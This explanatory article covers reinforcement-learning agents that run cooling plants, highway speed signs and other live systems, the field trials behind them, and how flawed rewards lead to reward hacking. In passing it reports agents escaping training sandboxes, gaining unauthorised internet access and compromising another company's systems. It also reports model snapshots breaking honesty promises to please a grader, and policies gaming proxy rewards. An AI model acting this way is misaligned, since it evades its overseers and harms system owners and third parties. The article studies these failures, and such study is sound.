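# Reward-maximising agents that control live infrastructure without human supervision

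## What does it mean for a learning agent to run live infrastructure unsupervised?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Researchers built up the method largely on games and simulators, where a bad move costs nothing. Engineers have since carried it over to systems that people depend on, such as cooling plants and ride-hailing platforms, and AI companies use it to train the language models that now operate computers. An agent runs such a system unsupervised when its actions take effect before any person has reviewed them. (The phrase has nothing to do with "unsupervised learning", which is the search for patterns in unlabelled data.)

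### One controller, step by step

Consider a hypothetical agent that controls the cooling of a data hall, a room full of servers. Every five minutes, it sets the temperature of the air that the cooling plant supplies to the hall. Its reward for each interval is minus the energy used in kilowatt-hours, so using 40 kWh earns −40 and using 38 kWh earns −38. Regardless of the reward, the air at the server inlets must stay at or below 27 °C.

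That limit is realistic. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, publishes temperature guidelines for data centres. The second edition recommends 18 to 27 °C (64.4 to 80.6 °F) at the equipment inlet, according to the trade magazine Mission Critical. ASHRAE (2015) separates this recommended range, which manufacturers advise for high reliability, from the allowable range within which they design the equipment to function. A hall at 28 °C is therefore not an emergency. Any harm appears later, as less reliable machines, so a learning system can easily miss it.

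In the usual notation, the state $S_t$ describes the situation at step $t$, such as inlet temperatures, the weather and how hard the servers are working. The action $A_t$ is the temperature the agent sets. The hall then moves to a new state $S_{t+1}$ and the agent receives a reward $R_{t+1}$. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and today it is usually a neural network. Much of the theory assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Bista (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that agents in real systems often observe only part of the state. For example, a data hall may have no sensor for a slowly clogging filter.

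An agent that grabbed the best reward at each step would be short-sighted, so RL algorithms aim at the return, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Bista lists data-centre cooling among the tasks that have no natural end, and for these a $\gamma$ below 1 keeps the sum finite. It also determines how far ahead the agent looks. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the effective horizon at $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ that is 100 steps, or eight hours and twenty minutes at the cooling example's five-minute steps. A penalty that arrives a day later, after 288 steps, counts for about 5.5% of its size ($0.99^{288} \approx 0.055$), and one that arrives after a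 week counts for practically nothing. A policy that saves energy now but wears out a compressor within months can therefore be optimal under this formula.

Learning means changing the policy so that the expected return goes up. Since nobody tells the agent which temperature is right, it has to explore by trying actions whose results are uncertain. The simplest method is to pick a random action with some small probability and otherwise the action that looks best. If that probability is 1%, the cooling agent tries about three random settings a day.

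All of this happens in a closed loop. Unlike a model that only forecasts tomorrow's cooling load, a controller changes the hall, and the changed hall supplies its next observations, so one error can lead to more. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) uses a household thermostat to distinguish three kinds of feedback. Control feedback is the thermostat reading the temperature and switching on the furnace, which lets it respond to a cold snap that nobody foresaw. Behavioural feedback begins when the thermostat also adjusts its own settings from past measurements. Its current policy then depends on data that earlier policies collected, which makes it hard to trace a failure to its cause. Exogenous feedback runs through things that the designer left out of the model. For example, the occupants dress differently and other appliances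 draw more power, and both eventually alter the temperature that the thermostat reads. In the data hall, staff might move heavy computing jobs elsewhere because the room runs warm, which would lower energy use and raise the agent's reward for a reason nobody intended.

### Frozen, still learning, or loose by accident

An RL agent that runs a plant has usually stopped learning. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) write that most RL systems in real use follow a pattern they call train-then-fix, in which developers train the policy beforehand, often in a simulator, and freeze it at deployment. Their examples include controllers for stratospheric balloons and for tokamaks, the ring-shaped machines used in fusion research.

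A frozen policy has a large safety advantage because testers can examine exactly what will run. Its weakness is that it can't adapt when conditions change. Gazi and colleagues describe an agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo with a fixed policy, and they attribute this partly to an accurate simulator and partly to a problem that hardly changes between races. A data hall is harder to simulate accurately, and its conditions change more. Behdin and colleagues list ways that conditions drift after deployment: the agent's own actions change its surroundings, seasons change, hardware ages, the owners revise their goals, and situations arise that were not in its training. In their example, the joint of a simulated pendulum slowly rusts, and the frozen policy eventually fails while one that keeps learning maintains its performance.

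*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Precup, 2023) defines continual RL as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning. In one commercial example, described by Behdin and colleagues, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system in 2021 that learns from live outcomes which driver to send to which passenger. They report that it brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Another example is Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handles over 400 million requests a day and repeats a cycle of release, data collection and retraining every one and a half to two hours.

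A learning agent keeps adapting while it controls the live system. If it explores, its failed experiments affect real equipment and customers. Its policy also changes after testing, so the one running in June is not the one that passed the tests in March. A flaw in the reward keeps shaping its behaviour for as long as it learns.

Behdin and colleagues consider the objection that a frozen, thoroughly tested policy is safer. They answer that frozen policies either degrade unsafely or need human intervention, which has its own risks. This is a good reason not to trust a frozen policy indefinitely, but a much weaker reason to think that learning on the live system is safer, because the commercial successes they cite come from settings where mistakes do little harm, such as a programmer ignoring a bad suggestion or a passenger waiting a little longer. Even so, Lyft ran extensive live experiments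 before its full rollout, and Behdin and colleagues themselves advise keeping fallback policies ready in case the learning agent performs badly. They also concede that periodic retraining is a form of continual learning, so frozen and learning policies differ partly in how often they are updated. For safety, it is more useful to ask whether anyone tests each new version before it acts.

Sometimes an agent reaches a live system that nobody meant it to touch. Developers train language-model agents in sandboxes, isolated computers where the agent can run commands without affecting anything outside, but this isolation can fail. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the training of a coding agent named ROME, reports that a firewall detected unauthorised activity by the agent outside its sandbox during RL training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that research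 models gained internet access they had not been granted, during training runs begun in May and June 2026, and that models compromised another company's systems during an evaluation in July. An evaluation measures a model without updating it, so the July events strictly involve frozen policies.

An agent that escapes its sandbox during training has an unfinished policy and is still exploring. Nobody has set limits on the system it reaches, because nobody expected it there. Its reward comes from the sandbox task, so damage elsewhere doesn't reduce it, and if the escape helped with the task, training makes another escape more likely.

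### Two families of system, and what reward does in each

Controllers of physical equipment, like the one in the cooling example, read sensors and set a few numbers within known ranges. Language-model agents receive their task in words and work on computer systems through tools such as a command line. They can take any action the tools accept, which on an ordinary server includes deleting files, changing permissions and contacting other machines. Nobody can list all these actions in advance, as an engineer can list a chiller's settings.

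The two families also differ in how much of their behaviour comes from RL. A plant controller may learn everything from reward, while RL is one late stage of several in a language-model agent's training. ROME's developers further trained an existing language model on roughly 800 billion tokens (word fragments) of code, text and recorded agent behaviour, fine-tuned it on selected examples in two rounds, and then applied RL.

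Once deployed, such a model normally has no reward signal to maximise. Its weights stay fixed and nothing scores its actions. If the owner of a frozen cooling policy redefined the reward the day after freezing it, the policy would still choose the same temperatures. "Reward-maximising" describes how training shaped the agent. Controllers that search over predicted outcomes at every step are an exception, since they optimise an objective while they run. The 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, by the AI researcher Alex Turner, argues that reward instils habits in a network during training, and that there is no reason to assume the finished agent values reward itself. An agent rewarded for picking up litter may learn routines for finding and binning litter without having any concept of a score.

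Recent evidence makes it less clear how far this holds for language models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of a snapshot on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader (the automated process that scores the model) rewards. Then they gave the copies a task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. So during RL the model had picked up a tendency to do what it believed the grader rewards.

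These models were unfinished research snapshots, so the result does not show that released models behave the same way. It does mean that we cannot assume an agent has stopped pursuing reward just because no reward signal is present. Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor in deployment as a grader, and they expect a model of this kind to behave least predictably when it believes no grader is present, which is roughly what working unsupervised means.

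### Grades of supervision

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and gives the levels of driving automation as a later example. Four grades are enough for live infrastructure, and the cooling example shows how they differ.

- A person carries out recommendations. The screen proposes 23 °C and an operator sets it, or doesn't.
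- A person approves each action. The agent prepares the change and waits for consent. This is human review in the strict sense, and at one decision every five minutes it means 288 approvals a day.
- A person watches and can interrupt. The change takes effect at once, and the operator has five minutes to object before the next one builds on it.
- Nobody is there. The agent acts through the night, and a person learns of trouble from an alarm or from the damage.

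Only the last two grades are unsupervised in the sense used above, and how much they differ depends on speed. Five minutes is a workable interval for an alert operator, but a language-model agent can issue many commands in that time.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a comparable scale for software agents, with each level named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their approver supervises less closely than someone who approves every action, because the agent asks for approval only in risky situations that someone has specified beforehand. If that person failed to foresee a risky situation, the agent acts without review.

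Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. The same cooling policy could advise an operator one day and run the hall alone the next, with no change to the network. They distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out intended actions, which grows with the tools an agent has. The cooling agent left alone at night has complete autonomy but very little agency, because it can only change one number. A language-model agent with administrator rights has a great deal of agency even while a person approves its every command, and it poses a different kind of risk once that person stops approving them.

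Without prior review, a live system faces three dangers. First, the reward may be wrong. In the cooling example, the reward omits the 27 °C limit, so an agent that learned from reward alone would have no incentive to respect it. Second, exploration may do harm, because a random setting that is harmless in a simulator can overheat real servers. Third, some actions cannot be undone. An operator can restore a temperature setting at the next step, but not a burnt-out compressor or a deleted database with no backup.

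## How have learning controllers performed in working plants?

In 2016, software proposed cooling settings for Google's data centres and operators applied them. By 2018, the software was changing the settings itself while operators watched. Other teams have since tried learning controllers in commercial buildings, in their own or their partners' data centres, and on a highway in Tennessee.

### Google's move to direct control

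Engineers trained the 2016 system on past readings from thousands of sensors in Google's data centres (Evans and Gao, 2016, *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*). They used an ensemble, a group of neural networks that make the same prediction separately, to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE). PUE is the ratio of all the energy a building uses to the energy its computers use. Two more ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could check whether a recommendation would push the plant past its limits. Evans and Gao report 40% less energy for cooling and a 15% cut in PUE overhead, the energy that does not go to computing. Their evidence is a graph of one typical test day, on which they switched the recommendations on and off.

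*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators learned useful things from the system's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the operators asked for the system to do it automatically. This ended human review, and the engineers had to build something to take its place.

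The new controller reads the sensors every five minutes, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picks the combination that uses the least energy within a set of safety limits. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Two apply before an action takes effect. The controller drops any action it has low confidence in, and the system checks the rest in the cloud against limits the operators wrote and again at the plant against the plant's own limits. Monitoring for violations and communication between the cloud software and the equipment both run continuously. The other four safeguards cover how the controller hands over control. A violation triggers an automatic switch to a neutral state, the handover is gradual to avoid sudden changes in the plant, conventional rules are available as a backup, and an operator can override the controller at any time.

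Savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, while the number of training examples rose from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the extra data. But they measured savings against the plants' own history, so the figures also reflect anything else that changed at the sites during those months. They also say they limited the controller to a narrower operating range than it could have used and accepted smaller savings in return. They do not report how often a safeguard fired or an operator stepped in, which would be the most useful number for judging safety.

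People disagree about whether this controller is RL. The trade magazine Electronics Cooling described it as RL in 2018. Gamble and Gao never use the term, and they describe a controller that predicts outcomes and then searches for the best action, which is close to what engineers call model-predictive control. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, declines to count it as confirmed RL until a public first-hand source establishes that it was. Google's own researchers have used the labels loosely. Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) describe their server-floor controller as an application of RL in a paper titled *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*.

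The best evidence that Google's data-centre controller used RL comes from *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane. They say their RL algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres, which comes close to the confirmation Rawat asks for. The safety questions are the same whether or not the controller is called RL, because it optimised a number in a closed loop and Google kept feeding it new data.

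### A live trial in two buildings

Luo and colleagues also give a much fuller account of their trial than Google gave of its own. Their algorithm, BCOOLER, controlled the chiller plant at each of two sites, a university and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. A chiller plant cools the water that cools a building's air.

The set-up resembles the cooling example on a larger scale, with the same five-minute steps and the same kind of reward. At each step the agent receives 50 measurements, which the team selected from 176, and sets 12 quantities, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps. It must respect 59 constraints on its actions, such as a maximum setting for a chiller, and 24 on later sensor readings. The agent can guarantee that it meets the action constraints by never proposing a forbidden setting, but it can only predict whether it will meet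 the sensor constraints, because the weather and the building's occupants also affect the readings.

BCOOLER has no network that outputs an action directly. It searches, in these steps:

1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the action constraints, most of them close to the current settings.
2. An ensemble of ten networks predicts, for each combination, the energy use and the 24 constrained readings over the next 15 minutes. The average of the ten predictions is $\mu$, and their standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how much the networks disagree.
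3. It discards every combination for which $\mu_c + \alpha\sigma_c > u$, where $c$ is a constrained reading, $u$ is its upper limit and $\alpha$ was set to 1. More disagreement therefore means a wider safety margin.
4. In 95% of steps it picks the remaining combination with the lowest $\mu_E + \alpha\sigma_E$, where $E$ is energy. This favours settings that are cheap and well understood.
5. In the other 5% it explores. It picks at random among the remaining combinations, with higher odds for a low $\mu_E - \alpha\sigma_E$, which favours settings that might turn out to be cheap.

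Suppose the controller in the cooling example worked this way. For a supply temperature of 24 °C, the networks predict a peak of 26.6 °C at the server inlets, with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. The sum is 26.9 °C, which is within the 27 °C limit, so the controller keeps the setting. For 25 °C, they predict a peak of 26.8 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The sum is 27.3 °C, so the controller discards the setting even though the average prediction is within the limit. Suppose two of the remaining settings are predicted to use 38 kWh, give or take 0.5, and 38.5 kWh, give or take 2. Normally the controller adds the uncertainty and picks the first (38.5 against 40.5 kWh). When exploring, it subtracts the uncertainty and favours the second (36.5 against 37.5 kWh).

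At 288 steps a day, 5% is about 14 experiments on each day that BCOOLER was in control. It ran these experiments on live equipment, but only tried settings that the networks predicted would be safe. The networks were retrained daily on all the data collected so far, so the policy also changed during the trial.

BCOOLER was closely supervised. Its settings took effect only after an operator had flipped a switch, and the building management system could still modify any action that failed that system's own safety checks. The old rule-based controller took over again if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permissible action. Trane and the research team could each switch BCOOLER off, and an operator then had to switch it back on by hand.

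BCOOLER and the old controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site. The team excluded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. These savings are more credible because this method is much better than comparing against a plant's past energy use, and because Trane had tuned the old controller beforehand. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment runs near its maximum and there is less to optimise. BCOOLER broke some limits on sensor readings, at a rate that Luo and colleagues call comparable to the old controller's.

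### What went wrong in the trial

The first serious problem was that the networks' predictions hardly depended on the agent's actions. The networks had learned from records of the old controller, which followed fixed rules and hardly varied many of its settings. A network could therefore predict energy use well from the weather and the load alone, but not how it would change if a setting changed. Luo and colleagues found this by testing whether the predictions moved in the right direction. For instance, records show that two chillers use more energy than one when the load is light, and the networks should predict the same. They eventually checked a few dozen such relationships before deploying a new model. To repair the networks, they cut down the inputs, accepting a larger prediction error in some cases. They also trained only on data from BCOOLER's own experiments on the real plant, although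 they had about ten times as much from the old controller.

Sensor readings also drifted over months and jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors, and BCOOLER learned to work around these errors. In one case, the supply water was limited to 45 °F (7.2 °C) at a master sensor, but the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F so that the master sensor read exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it was if the master sensor was accurate. But BCOOLER had only the readings to go by. If the master sensor had been reading 2 °F too low, the same behaviour would have sent out water that was too warm while every recorded limit appeared to be satisfied.

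The constraints themselves needed fixing. Facility managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance. Some limits conflicted, so no combination of settings satisfied them all and BCOOLER had no actions to choose from. Others were so tight that the old controller violated them too, and some barred BCOOLER from sensible actions that the old controller took. The team worked with Trane to resolve the conflicts or relax the limits. This was reasonable, but it means that BCOOLER's compliance was measured against rules that people were still rewriting.

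The team wrote rules by hand to decide how many chillers run, instead of leaving this to the learned policy. Chillers should not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so the decision requires planning two hours ahead, and the networks had a horizon of only 15 minutes. The team also left the order in which the chillers start out of the experiment, because it changes only every few weeks. The trial therefore did not test how the learned policy would handle the decisions with the slowest consequences, including those that wear out compressors.

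### Learning away from the plant

A controller can also learn entirely from past records before it runs the equipment, without trial and error on the live system. This is called offline reinforcement learning. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a controller on 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms in a large commercial data centre in China. During training, a penalty kept the policy close to actions that appear in the records.

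They put the temperature limits into the reward, where BCOOLER had used a filter:

$$r = r_0 - \beta_1\sum_m f_m^3 - \beta_2\sum_n \ln\!\left(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\right) - \beta_3\sum_m o_m - \beta_4\sum_m \ln\!\left(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\right)$$

Here $f_m$ is the fan speed of cooling unit $m$ and $o_m$ is the opening of its cold-water valve. $T_n$ is the temperature at sensor $n$ in the aisles that supply the servers, $L_m$ is the temperature of the air leaving unit $m$, and the two $\rho$ are thresholds. The constant $r_0$ keeps the reward positive, and the weights $\beta$ bring the terms to a similar scale. Fan speed is cubed because fan power grows with the cube of speed. The logarithmic terms are smooth penalties. Before weighting, the penalty is about 0.05 for a sensor 3 °C below its threshold, 0.69 for one at the threshold, and 3.05 for one 3 °C above it. These penalties discourage violations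 but don't rule them out, because a large enough energy saving could outweigh them.

The data centre's operator first let Zhan and colleagues control 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, then 6, and finally all of them. Between January and December 2024 the controller ran for over 2,000 hours, sending commands directly to the units every five minutes. Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14% to 21% and no violations of safety or operational limits. The temperature threshold in the server aisles was 25 °C, stricter than the 27 °C in the cooling example.

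The two ends of that range are based on different evidence. The best result, 21%, comes from a single 24-hour run in November. Zhan and colleagues compared it with a few hours under the old controller in May, at a similar server load. In their longest test, which is more convincing, the learned policy ran four units for 14 days in June 2024, and the old controller ran them for the next 14. The policy used less energy at every level of server load.

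The researchers also built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where failures were acceptable. Two rival learning methods using the same kind of data exceeded the temperature limit there, while the researchers' own method did not. The clean record in the data centre is therefore evidence about one carefully chosen controller, not about offline RL in general.

Meta trained its controller in a simulator, a physical model of the building that predicts temperatures and energy use, because it judged learning on the live system too risky for its servers. Starting from real past conditions, Meta tried different airflow settings in the simulator and trained the controller to imitate the best ones. Since 2021 the controller has directly set the airflow at one group of data centres, where it has cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average. Meta reports that temperatures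 stayed within specification and that it is extending the method to its other existing data centres. The controller sets a single airflow value, and the limits on temperature and humidity are fixed.

### Beyond cooling

The largest trial by number of decisions is on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent … Speed Limit Control System* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 controllers that set electronic speed-limit signs along 17 miles of highway. Every 30 seconds, each controller reads the local traffic and chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. Together they make about 193,000 decisions a day, far too many for anyone to approve, and they made about 35 million in the six months after the system started in March 2024.

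The engineers trained the policy in a traffic simulator, then ran it on live data without posting its decisions, revising the system until they were satisfied with its behaviour. A US traffic manual allows the speed limit to fall by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next where traffic is slowing. The reward encouraged the policy to follow this rule, but the policy could still break it, so the engineers removed the forbidden choices and added further safety guards. The learned policy's choices were kept up to 98% of the time, and the remaining 2% amounts to about 700,000 overridden decisions in six months.

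The RL controller warned drivers of slowing traffic 14% more accurately than an earlier controller that did not use RL, and it reacted to unexpected congestion with 75% less delay. The crash rate fell by 26%, but this is a preliminary comparison of one year with another, and other changes on the highway may have contributed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, measured how far real traffic differed from the simulator and found the policy robust to the difference. A single bad decision also has limited effect here, since drivers can see the road as well as the sign and the controller makes another decision 30 seconds later.

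Heating trials have been smaller. Luo and colleagues mention a 2018 project that controlled hot-water tanks and heat pumps in 20 houses. Power grids are harder to control. *RL2Grid* (2025) presents a simulation benchmark that university researchers designed with grid operators in several European countries. The paper reports that existing RL methods struggle with the grid's complex dynamics, long-term goals and hard physical limits.

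Commercial operations have longer records. Rawat describes an RL system that manages stock for the online marketplace Tmall and covered more than a million combinations of product and warehouse by October 2025. When it took over fully in April 2025, goods spent one to two days less in storage and shortages did not increase. At the ride-hailing company DiDi, RL estimates the value of having a driver in a given place, and a conventional algorithm uses those estimates to match drivers with passengers every two seconds. In a two-week test across five cities, driver income rose by 1.3%. Rawat concludes from such cases that companies using RL in production confine it to one component of a system they already trust. The same is true of the cooling plants and the highway.

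### How strong is this evidence?

The four cooling projects each measured something different, so their percentages do not show which method is best.

| Source | What fell, and by how much | Compared with | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and Gao | Energy per unit of cooling, about 30% | The plants' own past | Nine months |
| Luo and colleagues | Energy of the chiller plant, 9% and 13% | Old controller on alternate days | Three months per site |
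| Zhan and colleagues | Energy of the air-cooling units relative to the servers', 14–21% | Old controller in other weeks or months | 2,000 hours within one year |
| Meta | Energy of the supply fans, 20% | Airflow setting of the old control system | "Past couple years" |

Trials that control only part of a building can also overstate savings. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, give the example of a controller that lets a single conference room cool down in winter. Heat flows in from the neighbouring rooms, which then need more heating. In the simplest case, measuring only the conference room overstates the true saving by the ratio $\alpha_{12}/\alpha_{10}$, where $\alpha_{12}$ is how easily heat passes between the room and its neighbours and $\alpha_{10}$ is how easily it passes between the room and the outdoors.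 In their simulated building, an apparent saving of $1.83 was really $0.62. Of the 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings that they discuss, only 34 controlled a whole building, and none of the other 46 explicitly accounted for this effect. The Trane trial largely avoids the problem because it metered the whole chiller plant. Zhan and colleagues' controller drew slightly more cold water from the central plant, but they checked that plant's pumps and water temperature and found no noticeable change.

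Trials on real equipment are also a minority. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classified 28 studies of data-centre control from their abstracts. Eighteen tested their controller only in simulation, and five tested it on physical hardware or in a working facility.

As evidence of safety, the trials' main weakness is that they are short. Suppose a controller breaks a limit at random, at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ times per hour. Its chance of running for 2,000 hours without a violation is $e^{-2000\lambda}$, which is about 6% if it fails once a month on average and about 80% if it fails once a year. The lack of violations in Zhan and colleagues' trial therefore makes monthly failures unlikely, but it would be likely even if the controller failed once a year on average. Ruling out yearly failures with 95% confidence would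 take about 26,000 hours, or three years, without a violation. The trial would also have to cover the conditions in which failures happen, such as heatwaves, broken sensors and sudden jumps in load.

The results also reflect the learned policy and its safeguards working together. Google narrowed the operating range, Trane's operators could switch BCOOLER off, and the highway's guards overrode hundreds of thousands of decisions. These trials are good evidence that a learned policy with such safeguards can save energy in ordinary conditions. They provide little evidence about how the same policy would perform without them, because the safeguards prevented the events that would have shown what it does when it goes wrong.

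Finally, the published trials are probably a favourable sample. Most were reported by the people who built the system, and a company that abandons a pilot after overheating its servers has little reason to write about it. We don't know how many such pilots there have been.

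## Why can a higher reward mean a worse result?

All the controllers in the trials above optimised a proxy reward, a number the agent receives that stands in for what its owners want. The true objective is what the owners want, whether or not they have written it down. When the two differ, training can lead to reward hacking, which means that the agent earns a high proxy reward in a way that fails the true objective. This can happen without any malfunction, because the agent has learned its task exactly as the reward defines it.

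### Three ways to get the reward wrong

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort the errors into three kinds.

- **Wrong weights.** The reward contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions. For example, it counts both travel time and hard acceleration but penalises acceleration too lightly.
- **Wrong quantity.** The reward measures something related to what the designers want, such as the average speed of cars instead of the time people spend travelling.
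- **Too narrow a scope.** The reward measures the right thing in only some places or at some times. A city that monitors speeds only on its motorways may push the congestion into local streets.

All three can occur in the cooling example. So far the 27 °C limit has stood outside the reward. Suppose the designers now move it inside, as the team at the Chinese data centre did with its temperature penalties. Their true objective is to lose one point per kilowatt-hour and 5 points for each degree above 27 °C at the hottest rack. However, the only sensor that feeds the reward hangs on a different, cooler rack. Over the same fifteen minutes, the agent can choose between two settings:

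| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used | 100 kWh | 85 kWh |
| Hottest rack | 26 °C | 31 °C |
| Sensor in the reward | at most 26 °C | 26.8 °C |
| True score | −100 | −85 − (5 × 4) = −105 |
| Proxy score, sensor on the cooler rack, penalty 5 | −100 | −85 |
| Proxy score, sensor on the hottest rack, penalty 2 | −100 | −85 − (2 × 4) = −93 |

With the sensor on the cooler rack, B scores 15 points higher than A on the proxy but 5 points lower on the true objective. This is an error of scope, and moving the sensor to the hottest rack fixes it. But if the designers also cut the penalty from 5 to 2, B wins again, this time because the weight is wrong. A scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 15/4 = 3.75 points per degree. To set the penalty correctly, the designers would have to know how much harm a degree of overheating does, measured in kilowatt-hours, which is hard when the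 harm is delayed.

Basing the reward on the wrong quantity would have the same effect. If the reward used the average temperature of ten racks, nine racks at 25 °C and one at 31 °C would give a comfortable 25.6 °C.

The rewards of language-model agents, which cover only the task in the sandbox, are an extreme case of the scope error.

### What happened as agents became more capable

Pan and colleagues tested nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards in four simulators: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and also scored them on the true objective. The true score fell as the agents became more capable with five of the nine proxies: one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four that rewarded the wrong quantity, and the only one with too narrow a scope. Nine cases are too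 few to rank the three kinds of flaw, but they show that a flawed reward isn't always harmful.

In one well-known traffic simulation, cars join a motorway from a slip road. An RL policy controls some of the cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The designers want short journeys, but the reward is average speed. Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks learned to stop their cars on the slip road and never merge. Average speed went up because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake. Average journey time also went up because the stopped cars were stuck on the slip road.

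The change from merging to blocking was abrupt. Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks by factors of 100 to 10,000, and in four of the five harmful cases behaviour changed suddenly at some size. They also made agents more capable by training them for longer, giving them finer control over their actions, or giving them better observations, and tested each of these changes in one simulator. Each also tended to lower the true score.

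A reward that worked well with a plant's last controller may fail with the next one. A cooling agent that sets one temperature for the whole hall can do little to favour the rack with the sensor. If an upgrade lets it open and close each vent separately, it can cool that rack and let the others get hot.

Two of the five cases are less alarming than they sound. In the COVID-19 simulator, the proxy left out political cost. The larger policy tightened restrictions early and kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the public may not accept restrictions before it sees many people fall ill. In the insulin simulator, the larger policy reduced the patient's medical risk, but they count it as a failure because the treatment cost more. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used a version of the same task but made health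 the true objective and cost the flawed proxy. These results therefore partly reflect a disagreement about which objective is the true one.

### Is there a proxy that cannot go wrong?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem its first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under one reward function and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under another. The two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

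$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, switching from one policy to the other raises one score and lowers the other, as with "always choose A" and "always choose B" in the cooling example. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable, and raising the proxy score can never make the true result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives one point each for the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen. This proxy is safe if the robot can't partly clean a room, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true objective. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on it than cleaning the other two rooms but leaves the owner with one clean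 room instead of two.

The safe version is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. One policy could clean only the attic, on a random half of days, and another could clean only the kitchen, every day. On average, the attic policy earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true objective, while the kitchen policy earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true objective. The proxy therefore ranks the attic policy higher, even though it is worse on the true objective.

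Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. Their first theorem covers sets of policies that contain an open set, which roughly means that all the action probabilities can vary a little in every direction. The set of all policies that choose actions by probability is one example. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. A proxy that ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does is just as good, but an agent can't learn anything from a proxy that scores them all the same. The result still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

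The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ counts how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. We can therefore picture each policy as a point on a map whose coordinates are these visit counts. A reward function is then a compass direction, and policies further along in that direction score higher. Suppose the proxy points north and the true reward points north-east. A step to the west-north-west gains ground on the proxy and loses ground on the true reward. Whenever the two directions differ, some step does this, and if policies fill an area of the map, there is a policy at the end of that step.

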